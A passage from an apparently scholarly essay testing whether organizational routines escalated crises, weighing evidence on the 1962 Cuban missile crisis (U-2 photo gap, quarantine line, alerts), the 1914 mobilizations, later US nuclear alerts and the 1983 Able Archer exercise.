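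Whether the crisis would have gone differently without the routine depends on what would have replaced it. In the case where both sides go one above, if A's order had been to match instead, B would still have reached level 5, nine hours later than A did under the original order. If A's forces had had no standing order, the climb would have ended at level 2. A's order was therefore necessary for the climb past level 2 if the alternative was no order, but only sped up the climb if the alternative was an order to match. The sensible comparison is with what A's leaders would probably have chosen if asked, given the time and information they had.

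The adversary's records also matter, especially their dates. If the neighbour's generals had already decided to ready their rockets by the day before the photographs arrived, the dispersal did not cause that decision. The effect of a routine may also fade. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, argues that escalation easily reinforces itself whatever set it off, because not losing becomes a goal once a crisis has begun. A routine might then explain how a crisis started but very little of how it escalated later.

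A routine can meet all four conditions and still have had little effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of escalation was 30 percent with the routine and would have been 25 percent without it. If the routine never prevented an escalation, then five out of six escalations in such crises would have happened without it.

When a crisis ends peacefully, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962, researchers can only ask how much a routine raised the risk of war. No document records that probability, so historians who agree on what the leaders knew and what the orders contained may still disagree about how dangerous a routine was.

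## Was the Cuban missile crisis driven by routines? The disputed evidence

The argument that routines drove the Cuban missile crisis rests largely on five episodes: the late discovery of the missiles, the air strike that Kennedy never ordered, the position of the quarantine line, a quarrel in the Navy's operations room, and the missile sites that Soviet troops left in plain view. Allison described the first four in 1968, when he had to work from official statements, memoirs and participants' recollections. The American government has since released minutes, orders and transcripts of tape recordings, and historians have used them to confirm some of his claims and correct others.

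### The late discovery of the missiles

Kennedy thought the date of discovery mattered a great deal. He speculated that if the photographs of 14 October had arrived a week later, his government would probably not have chosen as prudently. Allison argued that the routines of the intelligence agencies determined that date. Refugees had reported missiles in Cuba so often that the CIA's file of these reports for 1959, before any Soviet arms had arrived, was five inches thick, so the staff who checked them in Florida had little reason to hurry. On 12 September an agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on a Cuban road, but his report had to pass through a chain of other agents and reached CIA headquarters on the 21st. Two days earlier, the heads of the intelligence agencies had approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba.

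U-2s were the best source of intelligence. They flew over or around Cuba seven times between 29 August and 7 October, but after 5 September none of them covered the western end of the island, where Soviet troops were about to build the first missile sites. On Allison's account, the committee that approved the flights kept them away from the west after a U-2 flown from Taiwan was lost over China, because its members feared that another loss would cause an outcry and end U-2 flights. On 4 October they decided to look at the west after all, but the flight was delayed for ten days while the State Department pressed for less risky alternatives such as drones, and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilot should fly. Allison thought such a delay nearly inevitable, because "vigorous organizations are imperialistic".

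*The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland 2005) found that the decision to avoid western Cuba came from senior officials. On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, sent the reconnaissance committee three questions and gave it half an hour to answer. One was whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident. That afternoon he withdrew approval for the remaining September flight, and at a meeting in his office Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued against flying over Cuba and along its coast on the same mission. Rusk's concern was that if a plane came down after crossing Cuban territory, the United States would struggle to defend its right to fly over international waters.

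The CIA had proposed one long flight. The meeting replaced it with four short ones. Two stayed outside Cuban airspace, and the other two crossed small parts of the island, away from the west. Officials began drawing the flight paths themselves. The committee's chairman later said that when men of that rank do this, "good intelligence officers just listen". Kennedy approved the schedule the next morning. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wanted more flights, but he was on his honeymoon in France from 23 August to 23 September, according to the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*, a volume of declassified documents.

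So the gap began with a political choice to avoid losing an aircraft, and routines then made it longer. The CIA's practice was to launch a U-2 only if forecasters expected less than 25 percent cloud over most of the important targets. Four flights therefore needed four clear days instead of one, in the hurricane season. Holland reports that Kennedy also insisted that the CIA finish the flights he had approved before it asked for new ones. An attempt on 17 September met cloud and brought back no usable pictures. The pilots flew the four missions on 26 and 29 September and 5 and 7 October.

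In *Memorandum from McCone, February 27*, McCone circulated a background paper in 1963 that blamed the slow coverage "solely" on the weather. The paper lists the forecasts day by day, and there is no reason to doubt them. But it also describes how one flight became four, which is why the weather mattered so much. McCone had complained about the restrictions at a meeting on 4 October. Holland thinks McCone went along after the crisis with the administration's claim that it had found the missiles as early as it reasonably could.

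Official histories from the time need careful reading. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, reviewed the agency's performance a month after the missiles were discovered. In a covering note, he warned his superior that in the passage about a ban on publishing intelligence on Cuba he had tried to "write around the President's role". Several documents Holland used became public only in the two years before his article, so they were not available for either edition of *Essence of Decision*.

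In *Blind over Cuba* (2012), David Barrett and Max Holland blame the gap on the restrictions that Bundy and Rusk imposed, according to Coffey's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, a review in the CIA's journal. They reject both bad weather and bureaucratic infighting as the cause. They are right about who made the decision, but they understate how much the cloud rule and the fixed schedule added to its effect.

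Lehman concluded that there was probably no ballistic missile equipment in Cuba on 5 September, so a flight over the west at that time would probably have found none. Recognisable equipment reached the San Cristóbal area, west of Havana, on 17 or 18 September. The restrictions therefore delayed discovery by at most about four weeks, and by less if cloud would have grounded the planes anyway.

The ten-day gap from 4 to 14 October is a separate question. At the meeting on the 4th, the State Department won a delay until the 9th for a study of other ways to photograph Cuba. On the 9th, officials agreed to a single quick flight over the west, after an Air Force colonel put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. Holland attributes the remaining five days to bad forecasts and the time needed to train an Air Force pilot on the CIA's more powerful U-2. The switch to an Air Force pilot came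 from the rivalry that Allison described. But McCone records unfavourable forecasts on each day from the 10th to the 13th, so a CIA pilot would probably have waited too.

Allison also passed on a rumour that an Air Force pilot had tried a flight on 9 October and lost engine power. McCone's paper lists no such flight, but it mentions one on 6 October, along the north-east coast, that turned back with fuel problems. The rumour may be a garbled version of that flight.

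The agencies also worked together in a way Allison could not have known about. He credited a Colonel Wright with noticing that anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba were laid out in the same trapezoid used to protect strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. According to Holland, CIA officers had marked out a trapezoid near San Cristóbal from an agent's coordinates and invited Wright, who worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, to request the reconnaissance flight. They feared the White House would dismiss a request from the CIA because, after the Bay of Pigs, the failed CIA-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, Kennedy's advisers suspected the agency of trying to push him into another war.

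Scholars disagree about how much the delay mattered. Raymond Garthoff thought that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed nothing for Kennedy. Holland replies that finding them a week to ten days later would have been much worse, because analysts would by then have judged some of them ready to fire. On either view, Allison was right to ask why the photographs arrived when they did, but wrong to attribute their timing mainly to how organizations ordinarily work.

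### The air strike

Most members of ExComm, including Kennedy, at first favoured an air strike. Allison thought that many of them had in mind a "surgical" strike on the missiles, and that the Air Force never properly examined one in the first week. To guarantee success, its planners proposed to bomb every missile site, storage depots, airports and the Cuban guns opposite the American naval base at Guantánamo. ExComm members were bewildered to hear that this might take 500 sorties, or flights by single aircraft.

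The planners had ruled out any smaller strike because they classed the missiles as "mobile". On Sunday 21 October Kennedy asked once more about a limited strike, and General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, told him that it could not be guaranteed to be more than 90 percent effective. Allison writes, "That fact was false." He describes the missiles as mobile "in the sense that small houses are mobile", since civilian experts found in the second week that moving and reassembling them took six days.

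The military's plans were more varied than this suggests. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) describes the options in Plan 312, the plan for air strikes. The smallest, Fire Hose, was an attack on one or more anti-aircraft missile sites, and Shoe Black covered a wider range of targets. Both needed two hours' notice. The third, which would have destroyed all Cuba's defences before an invasion, needed twelve.

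But the planners had written all three plans before anyone knew about the ballistic missiles, and they added the missile sites to the target list only after 16 October. A president who wanted to hit only the missiles was asking for something the Air Force had not rehearsed. To that extent, Allison's claim about limited repertoires holds.

It is harder to show that this decided the matter. McNamara, a civilian who often clashed with the military, himself defended the larger strike on 16 October, telling Kennedy that the aircraft would have to attack air defences as well. This made sense because pilots bombing a missile site would come within range of the anti-aircraft missiles around it.

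The discovery that the missiles took six days to move also did not resolve Sweeney's doubt, because bombs can miss even a stationary target. If a strike had destroyed 90 percent of the 36 medium-range missiles that Garthoff lists, three or four would have been left, and their crews might still have been able to fire them at American cities. Kennedy did not know the exact number, but he had to worry about any that survived.

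Kennedy provisionally chose a blockade on Saturday 20 October, the day before Sweeney's answer, and opinion in ExComm had begun to move towards one on the Thursday. Allison gives a second reason for the choice, a moral objection to a surprise attack that would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". The Air Force's label "mobile" narrowed the discussion for a week, but Kennedy remained reluctant to bomb Cuba after the experts corrected it. He did not order the surgical strike when it became an option again, and he did not attack any anti-aircraft sites after a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on 27 October, although the incident met the conditions he had approved for retaliation.

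Kennedy's handling of the invasion plans is also evidence against Allison's proposition that people cannot substantially change a program in the situation that calls for it. Bouchard found that Kennedy never put even the preparatory phase of Plan 316 into effect. He authorized steps from it one at a time, such as sending a Marine brigade from California to the Caribbean. He had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe's governments went to war in 1914, and seems to have feared that a plan would be hard to stop once started. Officers had to write separate orders for each step, which helped overload military radio circuits, but the preparations do not seem to have suffered seriously.

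### The quarantine line

The quarantine was also partly new. On 3 October the Navy had issued a plan for a total blockade of Cuba, but Kennedy wanted to stop only offensive weapons. The Pentagon asked about a limited blockade on the evening of 18 October, and McNamara approved detailed orders on the 21st. Much of their content came from existing manuals. A warship would signal an approaching vessel to stop, then fire across its bow, then try to disable its rudder. According to Bouchard, the only major change to the Navy's draft was to take fuel off the list of forbidden cargoes. Kennedy and McNamara therefore chose a new purpose for the operation and read the procedures, though they wrote few of them.

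Allison thought he had found evidence that the Navy disobeyed Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. The Navy's plan placed the blockade ships beyond the range of Cuban jets. On 23 October the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested to Kennedy that a line closer to Cuba would give Khrushchev more time to decide. Published accounts reported that Kennedy agreed at once and overrode the Navy's protests. Allison doubted that the line had moved, and he tested the story against the movements of two ships.

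The first was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, which Allison spells *Marcula*. According to the Defense Department, a party from the destroyer *John R. Pierce* boarded it at 7:50 a.m. on 26 October, 180 miles north-east of Nassau. American ships had trailed it since about 10:30 the previous evening. Allison says only that "simple calculations" place the destroyer on the original line, but they are easy to reconstruct:

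- The trail lasted 9 hours and 20 minutes. At 10 to 20 knots, the freighter covered between 93 and 187 nautical miles in that time.
- The boarding took place roughly 400 nautical miles from Cape Maisí, the eastern tip of Cuba.
- If the freighter was heading for Cuba, the trail therefore began about 500 to 600 nautical miles out. The original line was an arc 500 miles from the cape.

The second was a Soviet tanker, the *Vinnitsa*. Allison wrote that it reached Havana on 26 October, where a dockside crowd cheered its crew for running the blockade. American officials said the first tanker to pass through was the *Bucharest*, which the Navy had hailed on the morning of the 25th. A ship making 10 to 20 knots covers 240 to 480 nautical miles in a day, so the *Bucharest* could not have reached Havana by the 26th and could not have been the same ship. Allison concluded that the Navy had probably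 refused to move the line, and that Kennedy had been forced to let at least one Soviet ship through to gain time. His 1971 book repeated the claim.

He was right about the line. Bouchard lists the stations of the twelve destroyers that formed it on 24 October, under the code name Walnut. The stations ran from 19°00′ north, 65°10′ west, near Puerto Rico, to 28°00′ north, 70°50′ west. All lay about 500 nautical miles from Cape Maisí, and the Navy did not move the line closer until 30 October.

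However, the *Marucla* is poor evidence for this. The *Pierce*'s assigned station was at 23°00′ north, 65°40′ west, more than 500 nautical miles from where it boarded the freighter. Destroyers regularly left their stations to refuel or to follow a ship, so we can infer little about where the line was from one ship's position on the 26th. Bouchard makes a similar objection to a 1978 research note in which the political scientist Dan Caldwell examined the positions of eleven American ships. Only five of those ships had stations on the line, and they were still sailing towards them until about nine on the morning of the 24th.

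The *Vinnitsa*'s arrival in Cuba has a simpler explanation. The CIA reported on 25 October that only two Soviet ships had reached Cuba since the 23rd, and that both had been well inside the line before the quarantine began. Bouchard identifies them as the *Vinnitsa* and a freighter carrying bombers. Allison used arithmetic to correctly rule out the *Bucharest*, but he did not consider that another tanker might have crossed the line before the blockade began.

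The remaining question is what Kennedy ordered on the evening of 23 October. His brother Robert, the attorney general, remembered an order to bring the line in from 800 miles to 500, but the line had never been at 800. Bouchard finds it inconceivable that the Navy refused a clear order. Kennedy's staff plotted the ships on charts in the White House, and McNamara visited the Navy's operations room at least once a day, so both men could see where the line was. On 20 October, Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, had been willing to consider a closer line.

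Bouchard considers two innocent explanations, that Kennedy mistakenly believed the line was at 800 miles, or that he wanted it at 300 and his advisers talked him out of it. But he thinks Kennedy most likely asked McNamara to delay the first boardings and suggested a closer line as one way to do it. McNamara then settled on a rule that the Navy could find and follow Soviet ships further out but could not board them until they reached 500 miles. This would have delayed the boardings without moving any destroyers.

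The reconstruction assumes that Anderson advised McNamara to leave the line alone until the Navy knew more about the threat from Cuban aircraft. But Anderson told Bouchard in 1988 that he had not tried to persuade McNamara or Kennedy to keep the line where it was. After 25 years, he may have misremembered, or the decision may have come about in some other way. Either way, the naval records contradict the second half of Allison's story, in which the Navy's resistance forced Kennedy to let Soviet ships through.

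The position of the quarantine line also had little effect on the Soviet side. By Bouchard's count, sixteen Soviet freighters that American analysts suspected of carrying military cargo were on their way to Cuba when Kennedy announced the quarantine. All sixteen turned back.

### The quarrel in Flag Plot

Allison writes that on 24 October Kennedy was worried that the Navy might blunder into an incident, and McNamara went to Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room in the Pentagon, to question Anderson. He asked which ship would make the first interception, whether it had Russian-speaking officers, and how the Navy would deal with submarines. When he asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo, Anderson waved a manual in his face and shouted, "It's all in there." McNamara replied that he didn't care what John Paul Jones, a naval hero of the American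 Revolution, would have done. Anderson ended the conversation by inviting him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

The scene is so neat that the exact words are somewhat suspect, but the hostility behind it was real. In his oral history, which Bouchard quotes, Anderson said he had wanted "a firm impediment" to direct civilian control of ships at sea. He was determined to prevent "any intrusion by McNamara or anybody else" in the operations of a ship or squadron.

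The quarrel is less clear as evidence about routines. Anderson had explained the boarding steps to Kennedy on 21 October, and McNamara had approved the orders that evening. The Navy's Atlantic command had proposed putting Russian speakers on the ships. So some of McNamara's questions were about procedures he had already accepted. He seems to have wanted control over when and how officers would apply them, which a manual could not provide.

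Anderson's resistance was also a deliberate choice by a senior officer who believed that orders should pass through the chain of command. That makes it a better example of bureaucratic politics, Allison's Model III, than of Model II.

Bouchard faults both the White House and military commanders. The White House would leave an operation to the Navy, suddenly take control of it, then turn to something else without telling commanders how much authority they had. Commanders already had formal procedures for handing over control of a unit by message or radio and could have adapted them for the president, but Anderson and his colleagues tried to keep the White House out instead. Kennedy and McNamara also gave far less attention to the hunt for Soviet submarines than to the boarding of merchant ships, although the hunt produced the most intense encounters with Soviet forces.

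### The missile sites in plain view

Soviet forces took great trouble to hide the missiles on the way to Cuba. Allison mentions agents' reports that the authorities had moved Cubans out of the port of Mariel, and that crews lowered trucks into the ships' holds, loaded them there, and hoisted them out under tarpaulins. Some Soviet units did not know where they were going and received winter clothing and equipment, according to Heitchue (2022). Yet at the missile sites, Heitchue writes, the Soviets made no attempt to hide anything from aircraft, although they knew what a U-2 could photograph.

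This is puzzling if one assumes that a single mind directed the whole operation. Heitchue argues that the Soviets were following standard practice, which fits Allison's Model II well. Units that had built sites one way at home would build them the same way in Cuba, unless somebody told them in time that conditions were different. The trapezoid of anti-aircraft missiles near San Cristóbal, which American analysts recognised from photographs of the Soviet Union, is a sign of the same habit.

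Khrushchev, however, believed that his troops could camouflage the missiles. Holland takes this from an account co-written by Anatoli Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped to plan the deployment, and adds that Khrushchev was wrong. If large missiles and their launch equipment could not be hidden on the Cuban terrain, different construction habits would not have kept them secret, and the fault lay in Khrushchev's judgment. Both explanations may be partly true. To separate them, historians would need the orders that the construction units received and evidence of whether their officers tried to hide the sites and failed.

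The missing camouflage revealed the sites before the missiles were ready, and American leaders correctly concluded that Khrushchev meant to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Holland considers this early discovery vital to the way the crisis ended, because it gave Kennedy several days to think before he responded. If routine was responsible, its effect was unusual, because it exposed a hostile action instead of making a harmless one look hostile. The Soviet army's habits would have spoiled Khrushchev's plan and may have made war less likely.

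### Where the claims stand

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and rivalry delayed the discovery of the missiles | The cloud rule and the fixed flight schedule stretched four short missions over weeks; the CIA and Air Force did dispute who should fly | Bundy and Rusk restricted the flights on 10 September and Kennedy approved; bad forecasts cover 10–13 October | Mostly a political choice, which routines made more costly |
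| The Air Force closed off a "surgical" strike | Planners called the missiles "mobile" and had no rehearsed plan for hitting them alone | Smaller strikes existed on paper; McNamara defended the larger one; Kennedy did not order a limited strike even when it became available | Routines narrowed the options for a week but did not decide the outcome |
| The Navy refused to move the quarantine line, so Kennedy let ships through | The line stayed at 500 nautical miles until 30 October | The *Vinnitsa* was already inside it; Kennedy and McNamara could see the ships' positions | Right about the position, wrong about ships passing through; no good evidence of disobedience |
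| The Flag Plot quarrel shows the Navy following its manual against the leaders' wishes | Anderson admitted that he tried to keep civilians out of ship operations | McNamara had approved the orders three days earlier; Anderson resisted deliberately | The conflict was real, but it was a struggle over control |
| Soviet troops left the sites uncamouflaged out of habit | Strict secrecy in transit and none at the sites; a familiar pattern of anti-aircraft missiles | Khrushchev may have been wrong to think that camouflage could work | Plausible but unproven |

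## Alert levels and mobilization orders

Alerts are a good test of the theory that routines escalate crises, because a leader makes one decision and thousands of people then follow instructions that the leader has probably never read. While ExComm deliberated during the Cuban missile crisis, nuclear forces on both sides were following their own alert procedures. In most accounts, the crisis lasted thirteen days, but American forces stayed at DEFCON 3 or DEFCON 2 for thirty, starting on the day Kennedy announced the quarantine, and Soviet forces were on alert for almost as long (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler 2013, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*).

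### What one order sets off

Each military force has its own list of alert steps, and governments keep most of these lists secret. The steps used by the American bomber force in the early 1960s give a fair idea of the usual sequence.

1. Duty officers recall the crews. They telephone people on leave, and if that is too slow they may ask the police and local broadcasters to help, in which case the whole town finds out.
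2. Ground crews fuel the aircraft, take nuclear weapons out of storage and load them.
3. Some bombers fly to other airfields, including civilian airports, so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at their home bases.
4. Others stay in the air around the clock with their weapons aboard, and tankers refuel them in flight.
5. Commanders gain more freedom to act. A wing commander who would normally ask before moving armed aircraft may now do so on his own authority, because headquarters could not cope if every wing asked.

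An adversary can detect much of the activity during an alert. Aircraft move between airfields, tankers fly at unusual hours, and radio traffic changes.

The two superpowers also used different alert measures. Podvig (2025) finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Nuclear-armed American patrols therefore apparently had no Soviet counterpart, and a Soviet analyst who judged them by his own side's practice might have found them more alarming than American planners did.

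The tension that leads to an alert also reduces the evidence officers need before they report an attack, without any leader ordering the change. This matters most when a warning is false. Barrett and colleagues describe the American system from about 1975, relying largely on Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. Warning officers gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and intelligence about the adversary's intentions, and positive indications from any two gave them high confidence that an attack was under way. In calm times the intelligence was reassuring, so satellites and radars both had to detect missiles. In a severe crisis the intelligence already counted as a positive indication, so detection by either satellites or radars was enough. Officers could also treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. Soviet and Russian officers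 seem to have had a similar rule, under which radar data alone could trigger a missile-attack signal.

Leaders rarely choose the details of an alert because alert levels are designed to spare them that choice. If an alert list had forty items that a leader could include or omit individually, there would be 2⁴⁰ possible alerts, more than a trillion, whereas the DEFCON scale has five levels. Officers bundle the items in advance so that one short message can start everything at once. A leader who changed the bundle at the last minute would risk making the actions incompatible, for example by sending bombers to an airfield while cancelling the flight that brings their fuel crews.

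Leaders can still decide where an alert applies. In October 1962 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister and a veteran of the First World War, opposed a NATO alert. Thinking of 1914, he told General Lauris Norstad, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, that mobilization had sometimes caused war. Norstad did not move U.S. forces in Europe to DEFCON 3 with the rest of the U.S. military.

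### The mobilizations of 1914

Mobilization was the early twentieth-century equivalent of an alert. A government called up its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by rail, on a timetable staff officers had prepared in peacetime. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, which it blamed for the assassination of the heir to its throne. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and France supported Russia.

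Allison uses Tsar Nicholas II of Russia as an example of a leader whose organizations left him almost no choice. He writes that the tsar's menu "had two entrees", full mobilization and no mobilization, and that partial mobilization was not an option. On Allison's account, the tsar ordered full mobilization without realising that it meant war.

Russia ordered a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary alone, on 29 July 1914, and a general mobilization the next day. Allison's claim that a partial mobilization was impossible therefore holds only in a weaker form. The army had a developed schedule for general mobilization but nothing comparable for a partial one, and the generals warned that a partial mobilization would disrupt a later general one. The tsar could order a partial mobilization, but only against the advice of the generals who would have to carry it out.

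Germany's war plan made Russia's mobilization schedule dangerous because it called for defeating France quickly, while the slower Russian army was still assembling, and then turning east. Every day of Russian preparation reduced that head start, so Germany was under pressure to act before Russia had attacked anyone. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wrote that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us". Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which Kennedy had read, describes leaders who tried to back away while "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

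Jack Levy's 1986 article *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* examines whether rigid military plans help cause wars. For this hypothesis to hold in 1914, the plans must have been too rigid to change in a few days, and leaders must have followed them for that reason. If a leader keeps to a plan because he wants its expected results, or because he already thinks war is unavoidable, its rigidity explains much less. The rigidity is fairly well established, at least for Russia and Germany, and historians disagree mainly about why the leaders followed the plans.

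The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued since his essay *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* that Europe's leaders knew what they were doing, and he returned to the question in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). On 24 and 25 July the Russian government approved far-reaching preparations short of mobilization and tried to keep them secret. Trachtenberg reasons that it would have acted openly if it had thought the measures harmless. On 29 July Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French urged the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations for the sake of peace, but to continue them.

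The Germans found out about the Russian measures anyway. Trachtenberg draws on a 1976 article by Ulrich Trumpener, which showed how much the German army had learned. He thinks the generals in Berlin pressed for action mainly because of reports of the measures. Germany saw the Russian measures and responded with a prepared plan, but the case fails the second condition for routine-driven escalation because Russian leaders had ordered the measures and foreseen the danger.

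Trachtenberg finds the argument that Russia's general mobilization cut short talks that might have produced a settlement powerful and largely correct, but he objects that the military measures had also started those talks. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought the Russians were bluffing until he learned of their partial mobilization on 29 July. At three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. A procedure that frightens the other side into bargaining may also frighten it into attacking, and Trachtenberg thinks either could have happened in 1914.

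The British moved too late. On 31 July 1914, Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, was ready to say that Britain would stand aside if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal, but news of Russia's general mobilization had already reached Berlin.

Other scholars give the schedules even less weight. Fritz Fischer, whose work shaped the debate from the 1960s, thought that Germany would have gone to war even if Russia had not mobilized, and that Russia's order gave it a pretext. Dale Copeland, in his reply to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement, so arguing over who mobilized first is a distraction. Herwig, in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, concludes that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately.

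A slower Russian timetable would have changed little if Copeland is right, but a few more days might have mattered a great deal if Trachtenberg is right that a settlement was possible, and the schedules helped to remove those days. On either account, the weakest part of the argument is the tsar's ignorance, which Allison's explanation requires.

### American alerts in 1960 and 1973

Nuclear alerts offer better evidence of ignorance among top leaders. *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, a 1985 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examines the three times the United States had raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, in May 1960, October 1962 and October 1973. Each time, American forces did things that civilian leaders had not expected.

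In May 1960 Eisenhower was in Paris for a summit with Khrushchev, two weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2. On the night of May 15, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates asked Washington for a quiet increase in readiness. The Joint Chiefs responded by putting American forces around the world on DEFCON 3. Bases recalled their people, and by the next day the alert was in the news. Gates had wanted commanders to be awake and in touch, but to outsiders the alert looked like preparation for war on the first day of the summit.

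The alert probably did not cause the summit's collapse on the 16th. On the morning of the 15th, before Gates sent his message, Khrushchev had given the French president, Charles de Gaulle, a statement of his demands over the U-2 flights.

The 1973 alert was meant as a signal. On the evening of 24 October, near the end of the war between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote that he might have to send forces to the Middle East alone if the United States would not act with him. Shortly before midnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a few other officials agreed to raise the alert level to DEFCON 3, without President Richard Nixon in the room.

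Kissinger wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert, but he did not want a public confrontation in which Brezhnev would lose face by backing down. The alert procedures recalled service members all over the world, which made the alert public, and it was on the morning news. Kissinger later wrote that this had shocked him, although it is hard to see how such a recall could have stayed private.

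Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings during the war, recalled that the alert puzzled those present and that they decided not to respond to it. The Soviet Union sent no troops, but Egypt had meanwhile dropped its request for a joint American and Soviet force, so even this restraint may have had little to do with DEFCON 3. Barrett and colleagues judge that the brief 1973 alert probably carried more risk than ordinary peacetime but less than the missile crisis.

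Nixon ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, found from declassified documents that he meant it to convince the leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. The alert was therefore a deliberate threat, but routines could still have caused escalation if crews took steps he had not foreseen.

### Strategic Air Command in October 1962

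American forces went to DEFCON 3 on the evening of 22 October 1962. On 24 October, as the quarantine came into force, the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. Armed B-52 bombers were already flying continuous patrols, and smaller B-47s had dispersed to other airfields, some of them civilian. Officials in Washington had authorized the alert, so neither the move nor its general purpose surprised them.

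General Thomas Power, who led the command, then radioed his commanders in uncoded English, which Washington had not planned. He told them that the situation was serious and that the command was in an advanced state of readiness. He asked them to use calm judgment, and to check with headquarters if they were unsure what to do and had time to ask.

There is no good evidence that Kennedy or McNamara knew beforehand that Power would send the message unencrypted. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, regarded it as an unauthorized attempt to impress the Soviet Union. Power may simply have wanted to steady tired crews, which much of the message was about. Either way, he acted on his own initiative and no routine required the message, so it is a poor example for Model II. Admiral Anderson, another senior officer, similarly stretched his authority.

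The Soviet side probably heard about the alert. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, historians who worked with Soviet records, report that Soviet military intelligence intercepted an order putting the command on nuclear alert. On 25 October, the day after the move to DEFCON 2, Khrushchev told his colleagues that he was willing to remove the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba. If the alert influenced him, it seems to have made him more cautious. Its effect is hard to isolate, since he also faced a blockade and preparations for an invasion.

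Soviet alerts are harder to interpret. Hermann wrote in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had mostly not answered American alerts. According to a declassified history by the U.S. National Security Agency, cited by Barrett and colleagues, Soviet strategic forces went on alert three times in September and October 1962 out of apprehension over Cuba.

Hermann was probably wrong about 1962, but this does not show that the American alert caused the Soviet one. The thirty days of Soviet readiness began at almost the same time as Kennedy's speech and DEFCON 3, and the speech alone would have been enough to prompt the Soviet alert. To show that the American alert routine mattered, a historian would need a Soviet order that responded to the bombers and could not be explained by the speech.

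A missile test in the same week is a clearer example of a routine that continued because nobody was paying attention to it. Early on 26 October, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas intercontinental missile towards a test range in the Pacific. The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis, and had since put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base and prepared them for war. An outside observer would have seen the base arm its missiles and then fire one.

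The officers at Vandenberg knew that the launch was a test. There is no sign that anyone in ExComm knew about it or that anyone asked whether the Air Force should postpone it. The launch therefore meets the first two conditions for routine-driven escalation, since the Air Force had scheduled it in advance and the leaders did not foresee it. It fails the third, because nobody has produced evidence that the Soviets noticed. They did not yet have satellites that could detect a launch, and a missile heading out over the Pacific would have been hard to detect by other means. The same oversight would have been much more dangerous in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had such satellites.

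### Able Archer, 1983

NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer every autumn, in which staff officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The November 1983 exercise took place during one of the worst periods of the late Cold War. Soviet air defences had shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 two months earlier, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. The exercise was routine and not meant as a signal to Moscow. Some historians think it brought the world close to nuclear war, while others think Soviet leaders hardly noticed it.

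Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow had told its intelligence officers to look for signs of a surprise attack, and that the exercise had alarmed them. Benjamin Fischer, in a study for the CIA, and Peter Pry, in the book *War Scare*, took the Soviet fear seriously. Barrett and colleagues rely on both for their list of Soviet alerts around the time of the airliner's destruction and Able Archer. On this reading, all four conditions hold: NATO had planned the exercise in advance, its leaders did not expect it to frighten anyone, the Soviets watched it, and some Soviet forces went on alert because they thought it might be real.

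Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles, who have worked with records from the former Warsaw Pact, disagree. They find that Soviet and East European intelligence services monitored the exercise as they did others, and find no sign that the leaders in Moscow expected an attack. Soviet units did raise their readiness, but armies often do this when a rival is exercising nearby. On this reading, the Soviet alert was a routine response to a routine NATO exercise, and it ended when the exercise did.

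The two readings rest on different evidence. Gordievsky could report what Moscow asked its officers abroad to look for, but an intelligence service may order a search for signs of attack without believing that one is coming. The archives the sceptics use are incomplete, and the most sensitive Soviet military records remain closed. The sceptics have the better case about the leaders in Moscow, but it is still unclear whether some local commanders were afraid.

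Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, made a decision that mattered under either reading. He saw signs of higher readiness in Soviet units and advised against raising American readiness in response. If his command had been under a standing order to match the other side, like the orders in the earlier two-rule example, it would have given the Soviet units a real alert to react to. He had the discretion to do nothing, and he used it without knowing that anyone in Moscow might be frightened.

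### Surprise in Washington, little trace in Moscow

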